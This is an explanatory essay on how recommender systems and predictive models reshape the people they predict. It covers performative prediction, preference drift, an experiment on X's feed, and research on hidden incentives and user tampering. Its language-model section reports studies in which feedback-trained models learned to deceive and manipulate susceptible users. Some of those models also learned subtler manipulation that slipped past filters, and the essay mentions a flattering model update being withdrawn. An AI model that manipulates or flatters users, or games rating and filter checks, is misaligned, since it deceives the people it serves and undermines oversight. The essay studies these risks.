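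### Two machines that set each other's controls

Von Foerster next connected two machines so that each one's output also adjusts how the other works:

x(t+1) = D(x(t), u(t))

u(t+1) = S(u(t), x(t))

(D is a machine here, not the distribution map.) He was thinking of two people, and he defined communication as the eigenbehavior of the pair. His example was a culture in which two people who meet always shake hands, or always bow. At the video site, x could stand for the viewers' behavior and u for the recommender's model. What viewers do next week depends on what they do now and on the model, and next week's model depends on the current one and on the viewers.

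Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, gave performative prediction the same form. They replaced the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which takes the last data distribution d as well as the new model:

d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t))

The company then retrains, so θ(t+1) is the model that best fits d(t). Tr corresponds to von Foerster's D, and his S corresponds to a two-step rule in which the population reacts to the model and the company then fits a new model to the reaction.

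The lecture gives one general result about closed systems like this, which von Foerster credits to Francisco Varela and Joseph Goguen: "In every operationally closed system there arise Eigen behaviors." This is true of a deterministic machine with finitely many states. A closed machine with four letters and 256 states has only 1,024 combinations of letter and state, so within 1,024 steps it must return to a combination it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself. But some loops that work on numbers have no Eigen behaviors, such as the clip queue whose forecasts rose by one each round. The lecture doesn't give a condition for settling or a rate at which it happens.

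Brown and colleagues supply both. They use a single sensitivity ε that limits how strongly the new data depend on the old data and also how strongly they depend on the model. If ε is below 1 and the company never changes its model, the population settles into one distribution for that model, from any starting point. A stable pair is a model and a distribution in which the population has finished reacting to the model and the model is the best fit to the population. Brown and colleagues prove that weekly retraining converges to a single stable pair if

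ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

where β and γ are again the smoothness and convexity of the loss. For squared error, ε has to be below one half. Without memory it only had to be below 1.

One of their examples shows why the limit has to be stricter. Suppose each new outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the last outcome + 0.6 × the forecast. Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so the next outcome is 1 + 1.2 × the last, and the forecasts grow without end. Someone who measured only the immediate effect of the forecast would get 0.6 and expect the loop to settle. But each outcome also raises the next one directly. If the company held its forecast fixed and waited, each extra unit of forecast would eventually raise the outcome by 1.5.

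They also bound the distance between a stable model and the best one, meaning the model with the lowest loss once the population has finished reacting to it. The distance is at most 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)), where L limits how steeply the loss changes with the data. The bound becomes useless as ε approaches 1. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this definition of "best" only considers companies that choose one model and keep it. A company that planned a sequence of models might do better.

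Waiting to retrain until people have finished reacting is an obvious remedy for memory. Brown and colleagues tested it in a simulation with the credit records that Perdomo and colleagues had used. They copied the applicants into three groups, one reacting to the bank's current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Retraining every round always reached the stable model in fewer rounds than retraining every third round, but waiting took fewer training runs unless people reacted very strongly. At a moderate strength of reaction, the best-informed group got about 2 percent more favorable predictions than the worst-informed one over the first ten rounds, and waiting made little difference to this gap.

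Brown and colleagues concede that a company has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) does not assume such a map. It lets the data depend in any way on every model deployed so far, as data on a music platform might, and defines stability for a whole sequence of models. A sequence is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. This approach covers people with long memories, but the stability is weaker because the models in the sequence may keep changing.

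### A fifth of the way each week

To see what memory does to the clip queue, suppose that a queue of θ clips still leads viewers to watch 1 + θ/2 in the end, but that habits change slowly. Each week viewers move a fifth of the way from what they watched last week toward that number:

watched this week = 0.8 × watched last week + 0.2 × (1 + θ/2)

The engineers retrain every week, so θ equals last week's average, and the right-hand side simplifies to 0.9θ + 0.2. If viewers and forecast both start at 4, the next forecasts are 3.8, 3.62 and 3.46. The forecast still approaches 2, but its distance from 2 now shrinks by a tenth each week instead of by half. It takes 73 weeks instead of 11 to come within a thousandth of 2.

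Brown and colleagues give an example with the same averages, in which a fixed share of the data reflects the current model and the rest carries over from the previous round. Their convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that this loop settles, because its single ε has to cover both the strong carry-over (0.8) and the weak immediate effect of the forecast (0.1). That makes ε 0.8, well above the limit of one half. The loop still settles because the two effects add up to 0.9, which is less than 1.

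Slow habits cause more trouble for anyone who runs a test. Suppose engineers add one clip to the queue for a random group of viewers and check the results after a week. These viewers watch 0.1 more clips than the others, so the engineers conclude that people mostly ignore the queue. If they kept the longer queue in place, the difference would rise to 0.34 after five weeks and eventually to 0.5. The difference would take 14 weeks to reach 95 percent of its final size.

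The short test also misleads them about retraining. Each round leaves nine tenths of the gap, but they would expect it to leave only one tenth if they took 0.1 to be the whole response.

Switching the queue off for a week is just as misleading. Viewers who had settled at two clips would watch 1.8, so the engineers would credit the queue with a fifth of a clip, when it is responsible for a whole one. Even if perfectly randomized, all of these tests fail because they end too soon.

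### Tastes that drift toward what people are shown

Viewers in this example return to one clip a night if the queue stays off long enough. In some models of recommendation, nothing brings people back to where they started. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item by a number that can rise or fall without limit. It calls the user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began.

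They prove two theorems about an item that the system keeps showing forever. In the weaker form of degeneracy, interest swings further and further from its starting point but may return in between. Apart from a technical condition, this requires only that there be some level above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. This requirement is so mild that a taste that moved up or down one step a week on the toss of a coin would meet it, whatever the viewer watched. Weak degeneracy is therefore no evidence of an echo chamber.

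In the stronger form, interest goes toward plus or minus infinity and does not return. This requires reinforcement, meaning that interest must rise on average by at least some fixed amount when it is already high, and fall on average when it is very low. The size of each step must also be limited.

If interest grows this way, a recommender that keeps showing the item can change only how fast that happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items for 5,000 rounds, with five items shown per round. The user was more likely to click on items that interested them more. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by a small amount specific to that item, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

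Users' interests drifted under all five recommenders tested, and slowest under one that chose items at random. They drifted faster under two standard learning algorithms, which estimate what the user likes from clicks while still trying other items. Drift was faster still under a recommender that was given the user's exact current interests, and fastest under one that was given how strongly each item would reinforce itself and always showed the strongest. Under every recommender except the random one, the user soon saw little besides the same five items.

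A more accurate model therefore made things worse here. Adding a little noise to the exact recommender's ranking at first sped up the drift, because it gave strongly self-reinforcing items a chance to reach the top. Larger amounts of noise slowed it down again. Combining continued random exploration with a steady supply of new items worked best, because no single item came up too often. With a growing supply, random choice stopped the drift, and so did a learning algorithm that tries every new item before repeating an old one. Interests kept drifting under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge, even with the new supply.

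Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, track the direction of a person's taste instead of its strength. A taste p and an item q are both arrows of length one, with a coordinate for each attribute, such as repair or cooking. The person's rating of the item is the product p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After each item, her taste changes to

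p + η(p·q)q, scaled back to length one

where η is the size of the step. She moves toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes, a pattern called biased assimilation.

Suppose a viewer likes repair and cooking equally and would rate a pure clip on either subject at 0.71. If η is 0.1 and the site shows her only repair clips, each clip multiplies the repair part of her taste by 1.1 before the rescaling. After ten clips, she rates repair at 0.93 and cooking at 0.36. The site now gets much higher ratings from her, although it has learned nothing about her.

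Dean and Morgenstern prove that a site can pick any item a person likes even slightly, keep showing it, and lose only a fixed total amount of rating compared with a perfect recommender, however long it runs. If the site shows each person the nearest available item, each person's taste converges on that item. Dean and Morgenstern call this result mode collapse. Tastes can form as many clusters as there are items, but the variety within each cluster disappears. In polarization, by contrast, people who all see the same content end up at two opposite poles.

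They then ask whether a site could recommend things people like without changing their tastes. Always showing the nearest item fails unless it matches the person's taste exactly. A random mix can work if the site draws items with fixed probabilities, chosen so that the average update stretches the person's original taste more than any other direction. That taste is then the dominant eigenvector of the average update. It is also an eigenbehavior in von Foerster's sense, because the average update leaves its direction unchanged.

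To keep our viewer's taste near the middle, the site needs clips that mix repair and cooking, some with more repair and some with more cooking. Both kinds pull her back toward the middle when she strays. If the site instead tossed a coin between pure repair clips and pure cooking clips, a chance run of repair clips would shift her taste toward repair, and nothing in the formula would shift it back.

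The guarantee also assumes that each item changes a person's taste less than the one before, and that her original taste is known. That taste is hard to measure because the site has to show her things to find out what she likes, and showing her things changes what she likes. This is von Foerster's problem of the observer inside the system. Dean and Morgenstern partly solve it by proving that noise-free ratings can identify the original taste, at least among nearby candidates, if the items shown cover every attribute. They leave noisy ratings to future work.

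Both papers derive their results from an assumed rule for how tastes change, and neither fits the rule to data from real people. The results depend almost entirely on whether the rule makes exposure increase or decrease liking. Dean and Morgenstern mention boredom, which reverses the feedback because people like an item less the more they see it. In a simple linear version of their own model, Jiang and colleagues find that interest can also settle, as the clip queue does. Experiments are needed to determine whether real exposure has a lasting effect on tastes.

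### Switching X's feed on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on the social network X, which they reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which selects and reorders posts and adds some from strangers, and a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. The researchers recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one.

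Before the experiment, 3,759 participants (76 percent) had used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 (24 percent) the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared those who switched feeds with those who did not, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

Switching it on made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current news rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21), a small but clear effect for seven weeks. Party identification and hostility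 toward the other party didn't change. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, since Democrats hardly moved.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political opinions. The same index changed by 0.02 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction. This comparison included three times as many people as the one for switching the algorithm on, so an equally large shift back should have been detectable. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off, which many readers could have taken to mean that feed algorithms don't affect opinions.

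Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 20 percent more conservative posts, 27 percent more posts by political activists, and 58 percent fewer posts by news organizations. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the accounts they already followed, so they still got posts from those accounts in the chronological feed. By the end, if people who had switched the algorithm on had viewed the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had used the chronological feed throughout.

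A follow list is an internal state in von Foerster's sense, but unlike most such states, it can be read by an outsider. Two people can choose the same chronological setting and see different posts because what the algorithm once showed them led them to follow different accounts.

But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm both on and off, so it doesn't show whether switching off undoes the effects of switching on. The people who switched off had already been using the algorithm before the study, either by choice or by default. They were younger on average and less likely to have a college degree than the chronological users. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't remove the difference in results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might explain it. Perhaps the algorithm had never changed the opinions of the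 people who switched off, so there was nothing to undo.

Seven weeks may also have been too short. If opinions drifted back by 20 percent of the remaining distance each week, like the viewing habits in the clip queue, 79 percent of the effect would have faded by the end of the study. At 2 percent per week, only 13 percent would have faded, and a survey of this size could easily miss so small a change.

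A direct test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of users with chronological feeds and later switch it off for a random half of them. It could also restore the old follow lists of some of those switched back. If only the users with restored lists returned to their earlier opinions, the lasting effect would come from changes to their accounts, which X could quickly reverse. If nobody's opinions returned, the exposure would have changed the users themselves.

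## When changing people improves the system's score

A platform that changes its users may also change how well its own model scores. Weekly retraining doesn't account for this, so it can miss the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it. Even if retraining happens to reach the optimum, it can move away from it again.

### A forecast that is wrong and scores better

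So far, only the average number of clips watched has mattered in the clip queue example. Suppose the queue also affects how much viewers differ from one another. If the site forecasts θ clips and queues that many, with θ at least 0 and less than 4, viewers still watch 1 + θ/2 clips on average. The variance (the average squared distance from that average) is 2 − θ/2. A longer queue makes viewers more alike, perhaps because people who would have stopped after one clip let the next one play.

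The engineers use half the squared error as their loss, so the performative risk is

PR(θ) = ½(1 − θ/2)² + ½(2 − θ/2)

The first part comes from the gap between the forecast and the average, and the second from the variance. Retraining can reduce only the first part, because no forecast can change the spread of data that the engineers have already collected. Retraining therefore settles on a forecast of 2 again, where the first part is zero and the risk is 0.5. For example, if 100 of 200 viewers watch one clip and the other 100 watch three, the forecast is right on average but wrong by one clip for every viewer.

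| Forecast and queue | Average watched | Variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (stable point) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.406 |
| 3 (optimum) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.406 |

The risk is lowest at a forecast of 3, although viewers then watch only 2.5 clips on average. Of the 200 viewers, 125 might watch three clips, 50 two and 25 one. The forecast is half a clip too high, but it has made people more predictable, which lowers the risk by more than the error raises it.

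If the engineers tried a forecast of 3 and then retrained as usual, they would replace it with 2.5, which would have had a loss of 0.25 instead of 0.375 on the data from the three-clip queue. Viewers would then differ more under the shorter queue, and the actual loss would be 0.406. The next round of retraining would raise the loss to 0.445, and later rounds would bring it back toward 0.5. Each week, retraining would lower the loss on last week's data, but the loss on the new data would rise.

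Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable point and the optimum can differ. In one version, an event has a 70 percent probability if the forecast is 50 percent, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to that probability. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because the event then happens 75 percent of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared error is about 83 percent. That forecast is too high, since the event then happens only about 77 percent of the time, but its error is lower than the stable forecast's because it makes the outcome more certain.

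They also proved a limit on how far apart the two kinds of model can be:

distance between optimum and stable point ≤ 2Lε/γ

As before, ε is the sensitivity of the data, γ the smallest curvature of the loss, and L the limit on how steeply the loss changes with the data. To derive the bound, suppose a company moves its model a distance d away from the stable point. This raises the loss on the old data by at least γd²/2, because the loss curves upward. The data can shift by at most εd in response, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd. The move can therefore lower the loss overall only if d is at most 2Lε/γ.

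The bound is reassuring when people hardly react, but it rules out very little in the clip queue, where γ is 1 and ε is at least one half. With no queue, the average is one clip and the variance is 2, which is possible only if some viewers watch three clips or more, so L is at least 3. The bound on the distance is therefore at least 3, while the actual distance is 1 and the whole range of forecasts is only 4 wide. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal.

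A company that wants the optimum needs a method other than retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to certify an optimum, engineers would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that it would itself produce. Making small experimental changes to the model reliably leads to the optimum only if the performative risk is itself bowl-shaped. Perdomo and colleagues show that this risk can be hill-shaped even when the loss is bowl-shaped and retraining converges. Miller and colleagues found conditions on the loss and the distribution map that rule out such cases.

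Without those conditions, a company must try models that are far apart. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a way to reduce the number of trials. After releasing one model, the company can calculate how any other model would have scored on the resulting data. If it knows ε and L, it also knows how much that score could change once people reacted to the other model, so it can discard some bad models without releasing them.

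### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two terms. Let φ be the model in use and θ a model that might replace it:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. A company lowers this first term by learning, and lowers the second by steering people toward behavior that its model scores better on.

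At the video site, φ is 2 and θ is 3. If viewers kept behaving as they do under the two-clip queue, a forecast of 3 would have a loss of 1, twice the current loss. But viewers respond to the longer queue, which lowers the loss by 0.625, to 0.375. Anyone who tested the new forecast on old logs would measure only the learning term and so reject the forecast.

The equation is true of any two models and any loss, so it can't show whether steering is intended or harmful. Steering is sometimes the purpose of a prediction, as when schools forecast which students will drop out so that they can help them stay. But squared error doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways to make a forecast come true. A system could reach a loss of zero by leading every student to graduate or by leading every student to drop out. Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute over whether to use performative effects or counteract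 them. They cite the philosopher Khosrowi, who finds both policies unsatisfactory because using the effects lets values shape a model in ways that may undermine its credibility, while counteracting them may give up real benefits.

In the example, the optimum stops at 3 only because the same number is both the forecast and the queue length. If the site could queue nearly four clips while forecasting three, almost everyone would watch three and the loss would be close to zero. Real recommenders can usually set the two separately, because the click predictor is only part of what determines what appears on the page.

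Better learning can also remove the reason to steer. If the 100 people who watch one clip are the same people every night, a model that recognizes them can forecast one clip for them and three for the others. Its loss is then zero if the site keeps queueing two clips for everyone. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report that personalization gives a firm more power to change behavior. They show that a firm can gain from steering only as much as this power allows, so a firm with no such power can reduce its loss only by learning.

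### Von Foerster's maze

Von Foerster used the word "trivialization" for turning people or systems into predictable, trivial machines. He discussed it in *Perception of the Future and the Future of Perception*, a conference address in Boulder, Colorado, in March 1971. He thought it reasonable that people want their toasters and cars to be trivial machines, and he described agriculture as the discovery that parts of nature can be made predictable, so that tilling today brings bread tomorrow. But he warned, "Trivialization is a dangerous panacea when man applies it to himself."

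Von Foerster's main example was school. A teacher asks when Napoleon was born and accepts "1769", but not "seven years before the Declaration of Independence", though both give the same year. Von Foerster described tests as devices for measuring trivialization, and a perfect score as the sign of a perfectly predictable student. At the video site, the score measures the model instead of the viewer, but it too can improve because people have become more predictable.

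The address doesn't explain how trivialization works. Von Foerster comes closer to explaining it in *Molecular Ethology*, a paper on memory research from about the same time, where he models an animal in a Y-shaped maze. A left turn brings a shock and a right turn brings food. The animal has eight internal states, and it turns left in states 1 to 4 and right in states 5 to 8. Food leaves its state unchanged, while a shock moves it to the next state, with 8 followed by 1.

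An animal that starts in state 1 gets four shocks, reaches state 5, and turns right from then on. To an experimenter who doesn't know the starting state, the probability of a right turn is 4/8 on the first trial, 5/8 on the second, and 1 from the fifth trial on. A statistician could fit a learning curve to these numbers. Von Foerster explains that the animal leaves any state that leads to a shock and stays in any state that leads to food. He concludes that the experimenter has learned about the animal by turning it into a trivial machine.

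So he did supply a mechanism, at least for the maze, but his model includes no reason for the experimenter to choose this training. The clip queue example does show why predictable viewers benefit the system, but it only assumes that a longer queue makes them more alike. A full account of steering needs both a process that changes people and a score that rewards the change.

A system's score can improve because people become more alike, even if no individual becomes more predictable. Suppose one viewer watches one clip every night and another watches three. Each is perfectly predictable, but a system that must forecast a single number for both can do no better than two clips, with a mean squared error of 1. If both viewers switch to three clips, a forecast of three has no error.

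The maze also shows that trivialized behavior may depend on the surroundings. The trained animal still has all eight states. If the experimenter moved the food to the left arm and the shock to the right, an animal in state 5 would take four shocks, return to state 1 and turn left from then on. Its predictability depended on the maze as well as the animal. Similarly, viewers who behave alike under one queue may differ again under another.

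### An incentive that retraining hides

Von Foerster's experimenter decides which way the animal should turn, but a recommender can produce a similar result without anyone deciding on it if its training procedure favors models that have changed people in ways that improve the models' scores. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested which training procedures do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training procedure would not learn to act on it, and revealed if the procedure would.

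Their first test closely resembles the clip queue. A program guesses two random numbers at each step, both of which average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now.

Programs trained in the ordinary way, by small adjustments that reduce the current error, kept guessing close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a standard method that trains many copies of a program in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth, then varies settings such as the size of each adjustment. A copy that happens to guess high gets an easier task, so it scores better and is duplicated. With large populations, the programs often learned to guess high, even though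 the loss function hadn't changed.

In the second test, a program chose at each step to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on both its current choice and its previous one. Defecting earned half a point more immediately but lowered the next step's reward by a full point. The researchers trained the program to maximize only the current step's reward, so it should always have defected. Programs trained with population-based training often cooperated instead. This counted as a failure, even though cooperating earned more over time, because the test was whether a program meant to ignore the future would do so.

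A simpler method, Q-learning, also failed this test. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. Krueger and colleagues set the weight of future rewards to zero and used no population, but in three of five runs the program still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. A program that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it credits the present choice with a reward that the previous choice earned. The video site makes a similar mistake when it credits repair clips with clicks that came from their place on the page.

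"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" proposes a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment so that a program rarely benefits from its own earlier influence. This nearly eliminated the problem in both tests. In some cases with small populations and frequent replacement, however, programs still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

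In a simulated news site, each article at the top of the page raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers with little interest in the top articles visited less often. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, with 20 copies of the network in each population, population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers visiting the site also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps it was usually down to a single type of reader. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change above 60 percent accuracy and less below it.

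Krueger and colleagues found that a change in the training method can increase the shift while the stated goal stays the same. They built the shift itself into the simulation, so its existence is not a finding. The simulation also shows that a site can raise its score without changing anyone's mind, by losing readers whose behavior is hard to predict.

### Showing people what they dislike

Population-based training found the benefits of changing users by accident, whereas reinforcement learning searches for them by design. It trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over a series of actions. If today's recommendation makes a user click more next month, those clicks add to the recommendation's reward.

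Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" for cases in which a recommender changes a user's opinions as a means to more engagement later. Their causal diagram of a recommender has one path from a recommendation straight to a click and its reward, and another from a recommendation to the user's opinions and then to later clicks. Tampering is learnable if the second path can raise the total reward. They say a recommender actually exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect opinions.

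Their simulated recommender chose 30 political posts, one after another, for each of five users. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views had increased polarization, though they emphasize that the rule is greatly simplified.

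They trained the recommender by Q-learning and evaluated it over 10,000 series of posts for each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the series learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. After that it could show them left-wing posts with more success than before. It tampered with every user except the centrist, presumably because a centrist had no opposing side.

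Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to take the strong-left user from 40 percent to the limit. Each one loses 0.3 expected clicks compared with a left-wing post, or 2.4 in all. Every left-wing post after that gains 0.35 clicks, so the strategy raises the total if at least seven more posts remain. With 15 remaining, it gains 5.25 clicks after losing 2.4. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click would never use this strategy.

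Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning because it provably approaches the best possible strategy. Their result therefore shows that tampering was part of a high-scoring strategy in this small world, but not that the neural networks used on large platforms would find a similar strategy among millions of users and posts.

Another possible fix comes from research on reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the function that computes its own reward. Designers could model a user's preferences at the start and reward the recommender according to that model instead of her clicks. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing her preferences. But if she became interested in politics for reasons of her own, it would keep making recommendations based on her old preferences.

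### Putting a price on changed preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to make such a fix workable in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They proposed that a company estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it, and penalize changes too far from a set they called "safe shifts".

To make the estimate, they trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. The network inferred each user's current preferences and predicted the next choice. To test a new recommender, they let it select a page for a simulated user, had the network predict the choice, added that choice to the user's history, and repeated. The method assumes that the rule connecting preferences to choices is known. It also needs past data from varied recommenders, because a network trained on only one kind of page has little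 basis for predicting reactions to another.

The penalty adds up the differences between each chosen item's value under the user's actual preferences and its value under the preferences she would have had after a safe shift. In the previous section, a viewer's rating of repair clips rose from 0.71 to 0.93 after she watched ten of them. If her original taste is the safe baseline, the next repair clip adds 0.22 to the penalty. The site can still show her repair clips, but it loses the extra credit for making her like them more.

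Carroll and colleagues considered original preferences a crude baseline because people also change for reasons of their own. They preferred "natural" shifts as a baseline, which they approximated by simulating users who received random recommendations. This baseline is not neutral in every model, since tastes in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues also drifted without limit under random recommendations, though more slowly.

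In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences toward a single point. A myopic recommender, optimized only for immediate engagement, did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted the other way. On the metric, the reinforcement-learning recommender scored 35 percent worse than the myopic one, which scored 40 percent worse than one trained with the penalty. The trained network predicted the changes almost as well as a calculation using the simulation's true rules.

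The myopic recommender's result shows that avoiding reinforcement learning may not solve the problem. Removing the incentive to change people doesn't stop a system from changing them, because it gives the system no reason to leave them as they are. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction, but they often prefer removing the incentive to rewarding stability because they don't want a system to resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

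### Language models that learn whom to flatter

A recommender can only choose among existing items, while a chat assistant can write whatever will please its user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when doing so earned better ratings.

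In one set of experiments, only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognize and manipulate these users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Average behavior is therefore a poor guide to what such a model has learned. A random sample of 50 conversations would include, on average, just one with a susceptible user, and there is a 36 percent chance that it would include none.

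The researchers also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful answers during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. A manipulative answer that passes the filter still earns a reward.

This differs from the clip queue because a manipulated user may give a high rating on the spot without any lasting change in what she wants. In that case, the model exploits a weakness she already had. It would be steering users in the stronger sense if its answers made them more susceptible, so that later answers earned better ratings.

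### What is known about real platforms

All four experiments used simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users would react. Training then showed whether those reactions could raise the system's score. The results are good evidence about training procedures, but they don't show how often real people react in ways that would let a system raise its score by steering them.

Companies have used the necessary technology for years. Kasirzadeh and Evans noted that Facebook had begun to integrate reinforcement learning into its recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues cited work by YouTube and Meta that had improved real products. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. To compare a stable model with an optimal one, a company would also need a record of how real people respond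 to a series of models, and Kehrenberg and colleagues could not find such a record.

The experiment on X comes closer, because turning on the algorithmic feed increased use of the site and shifted political opinions. But an algorithm can have both effects without one causing the other. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether people used X more because their opinions had changed, or whether their clicks had become easier to predict. For language models, the best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

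A platform could look for steering by training two recommenders on the same records, one to maximize today's clicks and the other to maximize clicks over the next three months, and randomly assigning viewers to them. After three months, both groups would get pages in random order for a few weeks, and the engineers would fit a new model to an equal number of clicks from each group. If the second group's clicks were easier to predict, the long-term recommender would have made its audience more predictable. The engineers would also have to check who had left, because a group can become easier to predict when its least predictable members stop visiting.

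## Whether recommendation makes crowds predictable and individuals powerless

In the clip queue, each viewer responded only to the site. On a real platform, viewers also affect one another, because the site ranks clips for each of them partly by what others have clicked. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy credits von Foerster with a guess about people linked in this way, now known as von Foerster's conjecture. The guess is that the more trivially people are coupled, the more the group will seem to them to move by itself, and the easier it will be for an outsider to model. If the conjecture is true of recommenders, a platform could predict what its users will do even as each of them feels carried along.

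### A conversation in Cuernavaca

The guess dates from 1976, when von Foerster spoke at a seminar in Cuernavaca, Mexico, led by Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial institutions. Illich was describing counterproductivity, his term for when a system escapes the people it should serve and defeats its own purpose, as when medicine damages health. Von Foerster recast this as circular causation between a whole and its members. Members can be linked more or less rigidly, and he called rigid links "trivial". The more trivial the links, the less an observer who already knows how the others behave can learn from watching one more person.

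He admitted that the conjecture sounded paradoxical, since the same rigidity that helps an outsider also frustrates the group's members. When people imitate each other, for example, an outsider can predict where the group is going. The members feel unable to change its course, although it consists only of their own reactions to where they expect the group to go.

This account comes from Dupuy and is quoted at length in *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden* (Chavalarias, 2015). In *Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information*, Muniesa (2025) reports that the conjecture appears nowhere in von Foerster's published work, including the 1981 collection Dupuy refers readers to. That collection discusses what an experimenter learns by making a machine trivial, but not people who lose control of a group. Muniesa concludes that the idea is "entirely" Dupuy's. The attribution does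 depend on Dupuy's word, but this conclusion goes too far, because von Foerster could have said it without publishing it, and Dupuy described the conversation in a 1982 book.

Dupuy, Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan later formalized the conjecture and proved it by applying information theory to probabilistic automata, according to the abstract of *Von-Foerster's Conjecture* (Koppel, Atlan and Dupuy, 1987). These automata are machines that move between internal states by chance, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the input. The theorem therefore applies to viewers only as far as they behave like such machines.

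In *Von Foerster's theorem on connectedness and organization*, Shanon and Atlan (1990) summarize the result as saying that elements that are more trivially connected have less influence on the whole. In the conversation Dupuy reports, von Foerster was instead describing how the whole appears to its members. People can have influence without noticing it, or believe they have influence when they don't, so evidence for one version is not necessarily evidence for the other.

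### Copying a leader and copying a majority

In information theory, one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose ten viewers choose between repair and cooking, each by tossing a coin. An outsider needs ten bits to know what they all chose, and he learns nothing about the tenth by watching the other nine. If nine viewers instead copy the first, he needs only one bit for the whole group. The outsider's half of the conjecture is therefore nearly true by definition, because links count as trivial when they make one person's behavior predictable from the others'.

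Whether individuals are powerless depends on who copies whom. If nine viewers copy a tenth, the nine have no influence and the tenth decides what everyone watches. But suppose eleven viewers each watch whatever most of the group watched last week. If eight start with repair videos, all eleven will watch them from the second week on. A viewer who then tries cooking videos for a week won't change what the group watches, because the other ten are still watching repair. Each viewer is powerless in this case, even though the group has no leader and nobody outside is steering it.

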